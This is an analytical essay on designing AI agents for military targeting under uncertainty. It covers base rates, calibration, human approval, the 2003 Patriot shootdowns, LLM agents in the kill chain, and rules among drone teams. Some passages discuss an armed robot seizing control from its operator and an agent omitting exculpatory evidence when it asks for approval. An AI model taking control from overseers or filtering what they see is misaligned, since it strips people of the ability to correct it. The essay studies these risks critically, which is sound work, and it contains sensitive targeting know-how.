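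Nobody has counted the fighters in the valley, so the captain has to estimate the base rate. A report of a planned ambush would raise the estimate, and the agent would then reach its threshold on weaker evidence. A false report would distort the agent's judgement of every person it sees that day.

The detector also identifies fighters only indirectly, through things they tend to have. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls these proxy features. A uniform is a good proxy in a war between regular armies, but a rifle is a weaker one because some civilians own guns. If A's software gives a 99% probability that the long object is a rifle, and 60% of people who carry rifles in the valley are fighters, the chance that the person carrying it is a fighter is only about 59%.

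Some weapons avoid this gap. Sari points out that a weapon that homes on hostile radar signals recognises its target by the same feature that makes it a target. A weapon that recognises vehicles from learned images depends on how well those images match what makes a vehicle a lawful target.

When no single feature reliably identifies a militant, software can combine many weak ones. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants, and proposed those above a threshold as targets. An operator then reportedly checked only that the person was male. The report's accuracy is disputed, and Wolf uses it as an illustration without assuming that it is true. If it is, the operator's check could catch the system's mistakes only when the proposed target was a woman.

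Wolf also shows why commanders are tempted to lower such a threshold. Suppose people who show every feature on the list are fighters 99% of the time, but a threshold that requires every feature misses half of all fighters. Accepting people who show 90% of the features finds more fighters but also misidentifies more civilians. Wolf advises measuring the error rate first, because nobody can judge whether a precaution is worth the military disadvantage without knowing how many mistakes it would prevent.

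### When a second look is really new

Attacking everyone the detector flagged would hit 47.5 civilians. Requiring a second, independent flag would cut that to 2.4 and let only 2.4 more fighters escape. Few precautions spare so many civilians while letting so few more fighters escape, but this result depends on the second flag really being independent.

Most second looks are only partly independent of the first. Suppose 40% of the civilians flagged the first time are carrying tools that look like rifles from any height, so the detector flags all of them again, along with 5% of the others. That leaves about 20 civilians alongside 45 fighters, and the probability that someone flagged twice is a fighter rises to 69% instead of 95%.

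The aircraft can make a second observation more independent of the first by changing whatever might have caused the first mistake. Aircraft A can fly round to see the long object from the side, or compare its heat image with an ordinary one. It gains almost nothing from running the same software on the next frame of the same video, or from a message from B that repeats A's label. According to Sari, Denmark's military manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another.

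New evidence can also be worthless. In September 2015, coalition airstrikes destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, and killed four people. Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* describes the 95 minutes of surveillance carried out over three days before the strikes. It showed unarmed men opening a gate for vehicles, which analysts took as a sign that Islamic State was controlling access. They didn't find the lack of visible weapons unusual, because the group tended to hide its weapons.

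Men open gates at family homes too. If an observation is equally likely at a home and at a headquarters, the fraction in the formula is 1 and the odds don't change, however many hours of it a drone records. Verifying a target therefore means looking for something that would be surprising if the target were civilian. An agent can apply this test automatically if it stores how often each feature occurs among civilians and among fighters.

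### What people notice and what they miss

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistake made by people with excellent information. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

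Three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent. The intercepts could have been accurate about an enemy somewhere else on the mountain. After hearing that the enemy was close, the snipers and gunners would have been more likely to see any movement as hostile, and they may have been watching the same figures. A program that treated the three reports as independent would have become very confident and made the same mistake.

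Ramos still argues for keeping people in charge of lethal decisions, because they can use context. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. A soldier can consider how the person behaves, what others nearby are doing and what would make sense in that place. Ramos accepts that software could have helped in 2009 by pointing out contradictions between the reports.

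That seems the right use for it, although the story shows that agreement between sources can mislead both people and machines, not that people decide better. A person's doubts do sometimes prevent a disaster. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of American missiles was false and didn't pass it on. But an army can't count on the person on duty to doubt a false warning. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, drew on recent American operations to recommend that states concentrate on reducing mistaken attacks, rather than only on where in the process a human has control.

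### How sure is sure enough

Doctors face a similar problem when they have to treat a patient without a certain diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for this, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate. Applied to an attack, it needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the person is a fighter, B the benefit of attacking if that is right, and H the harm of attacking if it is wrong. The expected benefit of attacking is pB and the expected harm is (1 − p)H, so attacking is better than doing nothing if

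*pB > (1 − p)H,*

which rearranges to

*p > H/(H + B).*

If the harm of a wrong attack equals the benefit of a right one, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95%.

The rule can also produce very low thresholds. Suppose someone decides that stopping a particular attacker matters nine times as much as sparing a civilian. The threshold then falls to 10%, and the agent may shoot a person who is 90% likely to be a civilian. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, considers this a fatal defect of weighing harms against each other. He argues that this method ignores the moral difference between killing people and failing to save them, and between killing civilians on purpose and by accident.

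The formula has practical gaps as well. It compares attacking only with doing nothing, and Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that it was designed for cases where no further information is available. It leaves out bystanders, whom the agent has to consider separately under the proportionality rule. Whoever sets B can also lower the threshold without admitting it, much as a high level of military necessity loosens the governor's limit on civilian harm. Even a threshold that sounds strict can permit many deaths. If an army makes 200 attacks, each at exactly 95% certainty, it should expect to attack ten civilians.

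Unlike the formula, the law provides a starting point by presuming that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. States disagree about how much doubt triggers this presumption. The Netherlands gives people the benefit of any uncertainty, according to Just Security. Sari lists several looser standards. Britain applies the presumption only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway requires that a target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. Its military manual used to say there was no legal presumption, but the current edition tells commanders to start from one, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025).

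Lawyers also disagree about whether the presumption covers what a person is doing as well as who the person is. The Lieber Institute article describes Michael Schmitt's view that an attacker who is unsure whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting could presume that the civilian is. Other lawyers answer that people often look suspicious merely because of where they are, such as when they approach a checkpoint. Under Schmitt's reading, the four people by the pickup would have much less protection.

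So a programmer can't copy a number from the law. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single threshold doesn't match how armies choose targets. Sari agrees and thinks the required certainty should vary with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. That is sensible for a commander who can explain the decision afterwards, but giving software the same flexibility without any limit would allow the 10% threshold again.

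Haque offers a way to combine the two approaches. An attacker must always reasonably believe that the target is a combatant, and above that minimum the required certainty rises with the cost of a mistake. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) would define the minimum as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and disagrees with Haque about giving extra weight above it to the difference between killing and letting die. For an agent, the combined rule is that it may use force only if

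*p > the larger of the minimum and H/(H + B).*

The designer still has to choose the minimum probability, and "more likely than not" is too low for a machine such as B, which doesn't have to protect itself the way a soldier does. B's probability estimates are also less reliable than they look.

### When the confidence is wrong

Software is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 95% of the people it identifies as fighters with 95% confidence should be fighters. A certainty threshold is meaningless without good calibration, because the agent compares the threshold with the software's own confidence estimate.

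A detector can lose its calibration when the share of fighters changes, even if the camera and code work correctly. Suppose engineers test it on pictures, half of which show fighters, and find that its flags are right 95% of the time. They set the software to report 95% confidence for each flag. Among the 1,000 people, where one in twenty is a fighter, a flag is right only half the time, but the software still reports 95%. Engineers can correct this if they know the new share of fighters, but in a war they usually have to guess it.

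Unfamiliar conditions are harder to correct for. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes how developers commonly split one dataset at random into training and test sets. The test pictures then come from the same places, seasons and cameras as the training pictures. A detector can do very well on such a test and still fail in the valley, where smoke drifts across the road and people carry harvest tools that were not in its training pictures. According to Corvinák's *Lethal autonomy, machine learning operation and predictability* (2025), machine learning in general predicts accurately only when new data resemble the training data.

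Software may also generalize wrongly from an unusual event. The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) gives the example of a system that might treat all ambulances as targets after fighters unlawfully use one. It also warns that biased data could lead a system to treat all civilian men as combatants. In both cases the software could assign high confidence to the wrong classification, so raising the confidence threshold from 95% to 99% might not prevent the error.

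Armies publish little about how often their classifiers mistake civilians for fighters, so outsiders have hardly any figures for judging a threshold. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) addresses an easier problem, combining evidence about an aircraft's type and behaviour to estimate whether it is hostile. Classification gradually got worse when the evidence strongly conflicted. The method also treats an airliner that appears to be attacking as suspicious, so misreading its movements could count against the people on board. Types of aircraft are far easier to tell apart than a farmer and a fighter without a uniform, and there is no reason to expect conflicting evidence to be less of a problem on the ground.

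A designer can add a separate test for unfamiliar scenes, which compares camera images with the training data and blocks any identification if they differ too much. It will miss scenes that are unusual in ways it doesn't measure. Disagreement between sensors is another useful warning, partly because opponents can deceive sensors. When A's heat camera and ordinary camera disagree, B should treat the identification as unknown rather than average the two scores.

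### Surrender, wounds and old information

Besides identifying fighters correctly, the agent has to recognise when one is surrendering or wounded. These cases are rare in most image collections, so an overall accuracy figure can hide total failure on them. If one picture in a hundred shows a surrender, software that never recognises a surrender can still be right 99% of the time. The designer needs separate accuracy figures for surrenders and wounds, measured on people of different builds, in different clothes and partly behind cover.

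The agent also has to combine its uncertainties. Suppose it may attack only if the chance that its target is lawful is at least 95%. The software estimates a 97% chance that a man is a fighter and a 96% chance that, if he is, he is neither surrendering nor wounded. The chance that he is a lawful target is then 0.97 × 0.96, or about 93%, so the agent must hold its fire. If the designer had tested each estimate against the threshold separately, the agent would have attacked, because both are above 95%.

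A small chance that someone is surrendering should be enough to stop an attack, without proof that a raised hand is a surrender. If the agent must be at least 95% confident that a target is lawful, it cannot attack a man who has more than a 5% chance of surrendering, even if it is certain that he is a fighter.

The agent must also lower its confidence in an identification as time passes. If there is a 2% chance each minute that a lawful target becomes a protected person, an identification that starts at 97% drops below 95% in little more than a minute. The 2% is invented, and the real rate could be far higher during a firefight, so the agent should check again immediately before any use of force. If it loses sight of the person, it should redo the identification from scratch, since whoever reappears may be somebody else. Sari notes that Norway's manual requires soldiers to identify a person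 again in that situation.

### What an agent in doubt can do

An agent that hasn't reached its threshold has several choices besides attacking and doing nothing. For the four people by the pickup, they look like this:

| Choice | What it could settle | What it costs the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Look again from another side | Whether the long object is a rifle | Fuel, and a delay in inspecting the bridge |
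| Wait | Whether the four go back to work or move towards the road | The trucks keep approaching, or stop and become easier to hit |
| Warn them by loudspeaker | Whether they leave when told to | Attackers learn that someone has seen them |
| Withdraw | Nothing about who they are, though it may calm frightened people | The trucks lose cover on that side |
| Ask a person | Local knowledge, such as whose pickup it is | Nothing if the answer comes quickly, but the link is down |

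An agent that can't be sure who is there should usually look again first. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* explains that doctors stop testing and start treatment once the probability of a disease is high enough. An attacker can't always stop checking at that point, because the duty to verify a target lasts as long as another check is feasible. If B is 96% sure and another look would take ten seconds and endanger nobody, it should look again.

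Warnings require much less certainty than force. If frightening a farmer counts as a harm of 1 and turning back an attacker as a benefit of 19, the same formula gives a threshold of 5%, so C can warn the four people on weak evidence. Their response is weaker evidence of their intent than it seems. They may stay where they are because they didn't hear the warning or understand the language, or run because they are afraid. If the agent treated either reaction as strong evidence of hostility, the warning would put civilians in more danger.

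It is hard to decide how much danger the convoy should accept while the aircraft check who is there. Haque argues that soldiers must take as much risk as they need to reach the required certainty, and hold their fire if they can't or won't. In Haque's view, they must also take further precautions unless these would increase their own risk substantially more than they would reduce the risk to civilians. This makes risking A easy to accept, but waiting also endangers the people in the trucks, including the four drivers, who are civilians too.

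It is therefore better to gather information early than to argue about the threshold later. If A takes two minutes for a closer look while the trucks are still several kilometres away, the drivers hardly notice, but the same delay could get people killed once the trucks are level with the track. The planner should schedule the look from another side first, then have C warn the four people while they still have time to leave. If they stay and the aircraft still can't tell who they are, B keeps its weapon locked and the drivers bear the remaining risk.

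## When the agent may start, ask, wait or refuse

When an agent is in doubt, asking a person is often its best option, provided someone answers in time. Whoever deploys the agent has to settle beforehand which decisions it may make alone, which it must hand over, and what it should do if nobody replies. An agent's permissions can be much narrower than its abilities. For example, Aircraft B can aim and fire without help, but the captain can forbid it from doing so.

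The simplest arrangement gives every type of action a fixed permission. For example, C may always climb to avoid a hill, but must ask before it leaves the trucks. Engineers can check such a list easily, but the permissions are the same in a quiet hour as in an ambush. Adjustable autonomy instead allows control over a decision to pass between the agent and a person during the mission, and the agent usually works out when to hand it over.

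### The price of waiting for an answer

Suppose that smoke rises near the bridge while the link still works, and C has to choose between going to look and staying with the trucks. C's software would choose wrongly 20% of the time. The captain, who knows more about the wider situation, would choose wrongly 5% of the time. A wrong choice costs 100 points and each second of delay costs 1 point. Asking cuts the expected cost of a mistake from 20 points to 5, so it is worth waiting up to 15 seconds for the captain's answer. In general, the agent should ask if

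*(e_A − e_P) × W > D × T,*

where e_A and e_P are the chances that the agent and the person are wrong, W is the cost of a wrong choice, D is the cost of each second of delay, and T is the expected wait. If a wrong choice cost 1,000 points, C could wait 150 seconds.

In the formula, the harm from delay grows steadily. In combat, delay may do no harm until a deadline, after which the answer is useless. The captain's advice about the track, for example, can't help once the trucks have passed it. The agent also can't know how long the captain will take, so it needs a time at which it stops waiting and a plan for what to do then. Sometimes it can extend the deadline, for example by having C ask the drivers to slow down while the captain thinks.

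The formula would be dangerous if applied to B's weapon, because if the agent could take a decision back whenever the captain was slow, the captain's silence would become permission to fire. The designer should therefore exclude the use of force from this calculation and have the agent treat no answer as a refusal.

### When the agent and the person disagree

Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey people unless doing so would break the First Law's ban on harm. In *Asimovian Multiagents* (2007), Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues applied both laws to teams of people and software agents, after such teams had failed in unexpected ways. They found three problems. Asimov wrote about one robot and one human rather than a team, programmers have to define "harm" concretely, and neither agents nor people have perfect information, so an agent may not know whether an order would cause harm. The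 researchers concentrated on the last problem and argued that an agent must notice when it is too uncertain and resolve the uncertainty while still following the laws.

In DEFACTO, a disaster simulator in which a person directs a team of fire engines, obeying the person's advice had sometimes made the team perform worse. The person can see the whole city but may not get accurate, timely information from each engine. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) therefore concluded in *RIAACT* that agents should neither accept nor reject human advice blindly.

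The planner tracks who controls a decision, whether that party has decided, and whether the other party agrees. The agent can transfer control, make the decision, try to resolve a disagreement, or carry out the decision. For every moment before a deadline, the planner calculates which of these actions has the highest expected reward, taking into account that the time each one takes is uncertain.

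In one example, the agents' steps took half a second on average, a person's decision took three seconds, and resolving a disagreement took nine. It was best for an agent in control to hand the decision to the person until 3.9 seconds before the deadline. If the person had control and only 3.6 seconds were left, it was better to return the decision to the agents, who would decide faster but less well. When the person objected to the agents' decision, it was worth trying to resolve the disagreement only if at least 14.8 seconds remained.

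Schurr and colleagues then tested the planner in DEFACTO with six fire engines. A simulated person had made a decision, the agents objected, and 8.7 seconds remained before the fires would spread out of control. Over 50 runs, the planner saved more buildings on average than a team that always accepted the person's decision or one that always rejected it. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve. If resolving a disagreement takes 3 seconds on average (standard deviation 1), the team almost always resolves it before the deadline. If it takes 12 seconds on average (standard deviation 2), the team resolves it in time only about once in twenty. The planner still did slightly better in that case, by a statistically significant margin.

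These results support leaving time for an argument, but the size of the benefit depends on how the researchers simulated the person and on their assumption that the agents' objections were useful half the time. The published rewards are also puzzling, because a human decision earns 7.5 points if the agents dispute it and 6 if they agree, although the paper describes agreement as more rewarding.

In the fire simulation, somebody's decision should go ahead when time runs out, because buildings will burn if the fire engine does nothing. A disputed attack should lapse instead. B should fire only if the captain and its own checks both agree, and either should be able to stop it. As a result, more justified shots will not be taken. If the captain and the agent each wrongly hold back from 10% of justified shots, and their errors are independent, 19% will not be taken.

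### Refusing an order

Some researchers would let the agent take control from its operator as well as withhold its agreement. *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, 2012) proposes a "contract" between an armed robot and its operator, with clauses based on the law of war and the rules of engagement. Each party monitors the other, and whoever breaks the contract loses control. The robot could also take over if it detected that the operator was exhausted or under too much stress. If the operator aims at a civilian and the robot does nothing to prevent the shot, the robot is as responsible as the operator. Punishing a robot makes little sense, so engineers would replace the faulty part of its program.

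The researchers planned to test this in two simulated battles in which people throw rocks or plant explosives. The experiment would push the operator towards an immoral response, and the robot was supposed to detect this and take control. The software couldn't yet observe the operator, so the researchers were judging the possible actions in advance. Such a test can show whether the handover works, but not whether a robot can recognise wrongdoing by itself.

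Taking control is also riskier than refusing. If B wrongly refuses to fire, its weapon goes unused, but if it wrongly decides that the captain is unfit and takes over, it acts against the wishes of the only person who could correct it. Under a safer rule, the agent may decline to use force but must always obey an order to stop or to lock its weapon.

Even a refusal can get people killed. Suppose gunmen are shooting at the trucks and the captain orders B to fire back. B's software mistakes a gunman's raised arm for a surrender and refuses, and the gunman kills a driver. Wrong refusals can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose carrying out 2 of every 100 orders to fire would hit protected persons, and the agent refuses half of those and 5% of the other 98. It then refuses about six orders, and is right to refuse only one of them.

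An objection does much less damage if the agent raises it as a question. The captain loses a few seconds, looks at the picture again, and confirms or withdraws the order. Questions are most useful when the agent knows more than the captain about what is happening on the ground. If the captain orders C to clear the cattle with its siren, C can reply that two children are in the field, and the captain will probably change the order. But if the agent asks five mistaken questions for every good one, the captain may start confirming orders without looking.

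The agent should therefore refuse only when an order would break one of its fixed constraints, such as the ban on attacking the clinic. When its evidence merely conflicts with the captain's, it should ask. Some constraints on attacking people will still produce mistaken refusals, and whoever approves those constraints has to accept such refusals in advance or allow an override such as Arkin's.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

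The 2003 invasion of Iraq tested how well people supervise a fast weapon. The American Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at those it identifies as threats. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot battery's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system electronically asked the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled its transponder without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly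 and trust the system, and they fired. If they had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed the procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry blamed several of the arrangements the crew worked under. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado because they covered many types from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The crew had also trained mainly on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.

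On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the soldiers had also broken standard launch procedures, but the public summary of the investigation didn't explain how.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas the Patriots defended, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very small error rate was likely to produce a disaster. Two of the Patriots' eleven targets were friendly aircraft, and the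 other nine were missiles.

On the other hand, none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. Waiting for certainty may let a missile through, and a crew that believes it is the target has a strong reason not to wait. The Defense Science Board still recommended giving operators more control, along with new displays, software and training.

Giving operators more control helps only if they have enough information to judge a target. The crew that fired on the Tornado was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The British inquiry thought that this picture would have made them more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. Without it, their main evidence was the system's own conclusion and the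 missing reply.

After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence branch worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation" (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal). Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's effort to make Patriot operators more vigilant, reached the harsher conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2017).

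Friendly fire has continued since. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to several factors and mentions the crew's stress from an unexpectedly early volley of drones and missiles.

If B asks the captain for permission to fire and sends only the label "hostile, 94%", the captain is in much the same position as the Patriot crew. The request should include the picture, any evidence against the label, how long the captain can safely wait, and whether a short delay is likely to settle the question.

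### Does approval still mean anything?

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that newer agents built on large language models will make the problem much worse. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The newer agents can plan a task, use sensors and other software, check the results and try again. Davidovic is mainly concerned with their use in combining reports from many sources into one picture and in managing a battle. It is unclear how far armies have got with either, but a Pentagon strategy of January 2026 calls for developing AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

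The argument starts from four features that make these agents useful, the first of which is initiative. An older system consults a person at points its programmers fixed, while a language-model agent can decide when to ask. For example, if it has a record that shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, it might accept a less certain identification or send another sensor instead of consulting anyone. Even if programmers write a rule about when to ask, the model may have to interpret it.

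People also find it hard to trace how the agent interprets evidence, such as a patrol report that conflicts with a drone's video. The agent breaks the commander's order into smaller tasks and changes their priority as the situation develops, so it partly redefines what the commander wanted. Because its memory keeps changing, it may respond differently to two scenes that look identical to an observer, who can't easily tell whether the agent knew more or made a mistake.

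Suppose aircraft A runs on such an agent while the link still works, and the captain tells it to keep the trucks safe. The agent decides that the four people deserve more attention than the bridge. It connects them with an old report of gunmen in pickups and sends the captain the picture of the long object, labeled "probable ambush". It leaves out an earlier picture of the same people cutting hay. The captain can still say no, but the agent has chosen what to ask and most of the evidence the captain sees.

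Policies call for "appropriate levels of human judgment" or similar. Davidovic proposes that any such standard should at least require a person's judgement to be part of the ordinary explanation of the outcome. If the agent chose and interpreted the data that made one truck a target and spared another, its choices explain the strike better than the captain's approval does. Davidovic concludes that armies can't justifiably use these agents for such work in lethal operations for the foreseeable future.

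One objection is that people already exercise their judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic replies that the agent changes its goals and draws on new memories, so the intentions of its developers and commander are too far from the outcome to explain it. But Davidovic admits that how far is "too far" remains one of the most important questions in the debate. The reply is also weaker when people set firm limits. If B never fires at the village because the captain put the village off limits, the captain's judgement explains why the villagers are alive, regardless of how the agent reached its decisions.

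Someone could also supervise the agent while it works. Davidovic takes this objection seriously, but argues that these agents process too much for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI tool that does its own interpreting. Davidovic leaves open whether that would be good enough. The reply doesn't apply to simple monitors, such as a clock that locks B's weapon after an hour, because they don't interpret anything. Davidovic's recommendations include guardrails and control rules that no language model interprets. These would also solve part of the problem with initiative, because ordinary software can force the agent to ask before certain actions.

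The last objection is that a person still makes the final decision to strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who charges an innocent suspect because a police officer sent the incriminating evidence but left out a video that proved the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of what to send explains the mistake.

This is the most convincing of the three replies, and the Tornado case supports it, because the crew approved a conclusion that the system had already drawn. But that happened in 2003 without a language model, so the problem is older than the agents Davidovic wants to single out. Human staff have always filtered reports for their commanders, and nobody concludes that this makes every commander's decision empty. A prosecutor who can demand the whole file is in a better position than one who can't, and the captain's approval would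 likewise mean more if the captain could open A's original pictures and had time to look at them. That is possible with three aircraft, but Davidovic is probably right that nobody could check enough of the material from a system that combines thousands of sensors.

Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, stronger oversight and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Above all, governments shouldn't treat human approval as the main safeguard where it can't work, because this distracts from measures that could.

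### When nobody can answer

When the link to the captain fails, approval isn't available at all. The aircraft need a default that someone chose before take-off, and there are four main options:

| Default | What the aircraft do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Fly home at once | The trucks lose their lookout, and nobody warns the villagers |
| Hold | Circle where they are with weapons locked | The trucks drive on without cover, and the circling may frighten people |
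| Continue protective tasks only | Watch, inspect the bridge, warn people and record anyone hurt, with weapons locked | Gunmen attack and the aircraft can't stop them by force |
| Continue everything | Carry on under the last orders, including any permission to fire | B attacks people whom no human selected, on outdated information |

Returning when the link drops is the easiest default to test, and it suits an aircraft that is low on fuel or has no urgent job. It is a poor choice for aircraft guarding a convoy, because it removes the protection when the convoy may need it most and gives an enemy who expects it a reason to jam the link. Holding position works best during a short interruption. It keeps the aircraft where the captain last saw them, but the trucks are moving and may leave them behind within minutes.

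Continuing everything protects the drivers most if B's judgement is good. But losing the link doesn't improve that judgement, and it cuts off the person who could notice a mistake.

For the valley, continuing only protective tasks is the best of the four options, but "protective" is too vague for a planner. It could cover following the pickup at low altitude, despite the risk of frightening the driver. Information can also be dangerous, because if C announces through its loudspeaker that there are attackers ahead, the soldiers may shoot four people who turn out to be farmers. The designer should list each permitted task and have C report what the cameras show, such as "four people beside a pickup, one carrying a long object", without guessing at their intentions.

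The three aircraft can have different defaults. Aircraft A has plenty of fuel and no weapon, so it can keep watching until the trucks arrive. B can act as a second camera with its weapon locked, although people on the ground can't tell that the weapon is locked and may still run from the aircraft or shoot at it. C should stay while it might have to warn someone, then leave with enough fuel to get home.

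The captain should choose among these defaults before the mission, because they know the route and are responsible for the people on it. The designer and senior commanders should first rule out options that are too dangerous, such as letting B fire without a link. The planner shouldn't be able to change the choice later, even if a change seems justified. The soldiers and drivers also have to know which default was chosen, or they may count on air support that isn't coming.

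Links often fail for a few seconds and recover, so the aircraft shouldn't change their whole plan at every interruption. B can lock its weapon after two or three seconds without a valid message, while the aircraft wait perhaps a minute before starting the rest of the default. If only B loses contact, A can pass messages between B and the captain. But a relay may carry too little information for the captain to judge a target, as the Patriot crew's radio contact did, so B's weapon should stay locked unless the captain can also see the current picture.

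When the link returns, B may receive an order that the captain sent ten minutes earlier, just before the failure. By then, different people may be standing by the pickup. Every order to use force should therefore carry an expiry time, and B should unlock its weapon only after the captain has seen the current scene and given a new order.

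## Keeping the constraints when machines negotiate with each other

The three aircraft can't reach the captain, but they can still exchange short messages to divide up the jobs and share what they see. Each aircraft can obey all its own constraints while the group endangers villagers, because a constraint on one agent's actions doesn't cover what the others are doing.

### Bidding for jobs

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a method that machines often use to divide tasks, and demonstrates it on a sensing problem. A machine with a task announces it, machines that could do it send bids, and the first machine awards the task to the best bidder. The group doesn't need a permanent leader, because any machine can announce a task.

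When A spots the four people by the pickup, it announces the job of watching them. Suppose each aircraft bids the time and fuel it would need, and the lowest bid wins. The designer can add a penalty for expected harm to each bid, or bar some aircraft from bidding. In this invented example, the expected harm of doing the job is 0.05 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.3 for C, where 1 means one person seriously hurt on average.

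| What the bid includes | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and fuel only | 5 | 5 | 2 | C |
| The same, plus 10 points per unit of harm | 5.5 | 7 | 5 | C |
| The same, plus 20 points per unit of harm | 6 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 20 points per unit of harm, with A further away | 10 | 9 | 8 | C |
| Time and fuel only, armed aircraft barred | 5 | No bid | No bid | A |

A penalty of 20 points gives the job to the aircraft with the best camera and no weapon, but only while it is nearby. The bar on armed aircraft works at any distance, but if A has gone home, nobody bids and the four people go unwatched. The designer has to choose a fallback for that case, such as having C warn them once by loudspeaker and return to the trucks.

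Winning a job shouldn't count as permission to do it. The scene may change between the bid and C's arrival, so a monitor outside the bidding should stop C from flying low over people, whatever the others have agreed. C then has to report that it has given up the job, or A and B will plan as if C were watching the pickup.

### Rules fixed in advance

The aircraft can skip some negotiations if they all follow the same rule. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies rules of this kind for mobile robots. A social law removes some of each agent's choices. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) defines a law as useful if the group's safety goals hold whatever the agents lawfully do, and each agent still has a lawful way to reach each of its own goals, whatever the others lawfully do.

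Their example is a ring of stations where two robots collide if they reach the same station. Under the simplest law, every robot moves one station clockwise at every step. Robots that start at different stations then never collide, and each can reach any station. But no robot may ever stop, and on a ring of 20 stations, a robot that needs the station just behind it has to take 19 steps to get there.

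Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore looked for minimal laws, meaning useful laws that become useless if any restriction is removed. These leave agents the most freedom to adapt. They proved that loosening a law until it is minimal is computationally hard in general, which is a reason to do it before the mission. The designer of armed machines may prefer a law stricter than a minimal one, because extra freedom also allows situations that nobody foresaw.

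In the valley, the captain could assign height bands, with A above 600 metres, B between 400 and 500, and C below 300. Aircraft that stay in their bands can't collide, and at most one of them can be low over the fields. Both guarantees hold without any messages, so jamming doesn't affect them. But A can't come down for a closer look at the long object.

A social law protects the group only if every agent obeys it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz point out that an agent with faulty sensors might break the law, and the guarantee then disappears. If B's altimeter is wrong, B may be in C's band while its software detects no violation.

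### Rules enforced from outside the agent

KAoS is a policy system for software agents and robots, developed with funding from DARPA and NASA, that doesn't rely on the agents' cooperation. As Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures*, its policies bind agents that haven't agreed to them and may have no record of them. But in Weld and Etzioni's method, the agent's own planner applies the constraints, so a faulty planner may ignore them.

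*KAoS Policy and Domain Services*, by Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes a system in which an administrator writes a policy that permits, forbids or requires some type of action by some group of agents. A program called a domain manager checks the policy for conflicts with existing ones and sends it to a guard on each computer where agents run. The guard passes the policy to enforcers, small programs that intercept agents' attempted actions and block those the policies don't authorise.

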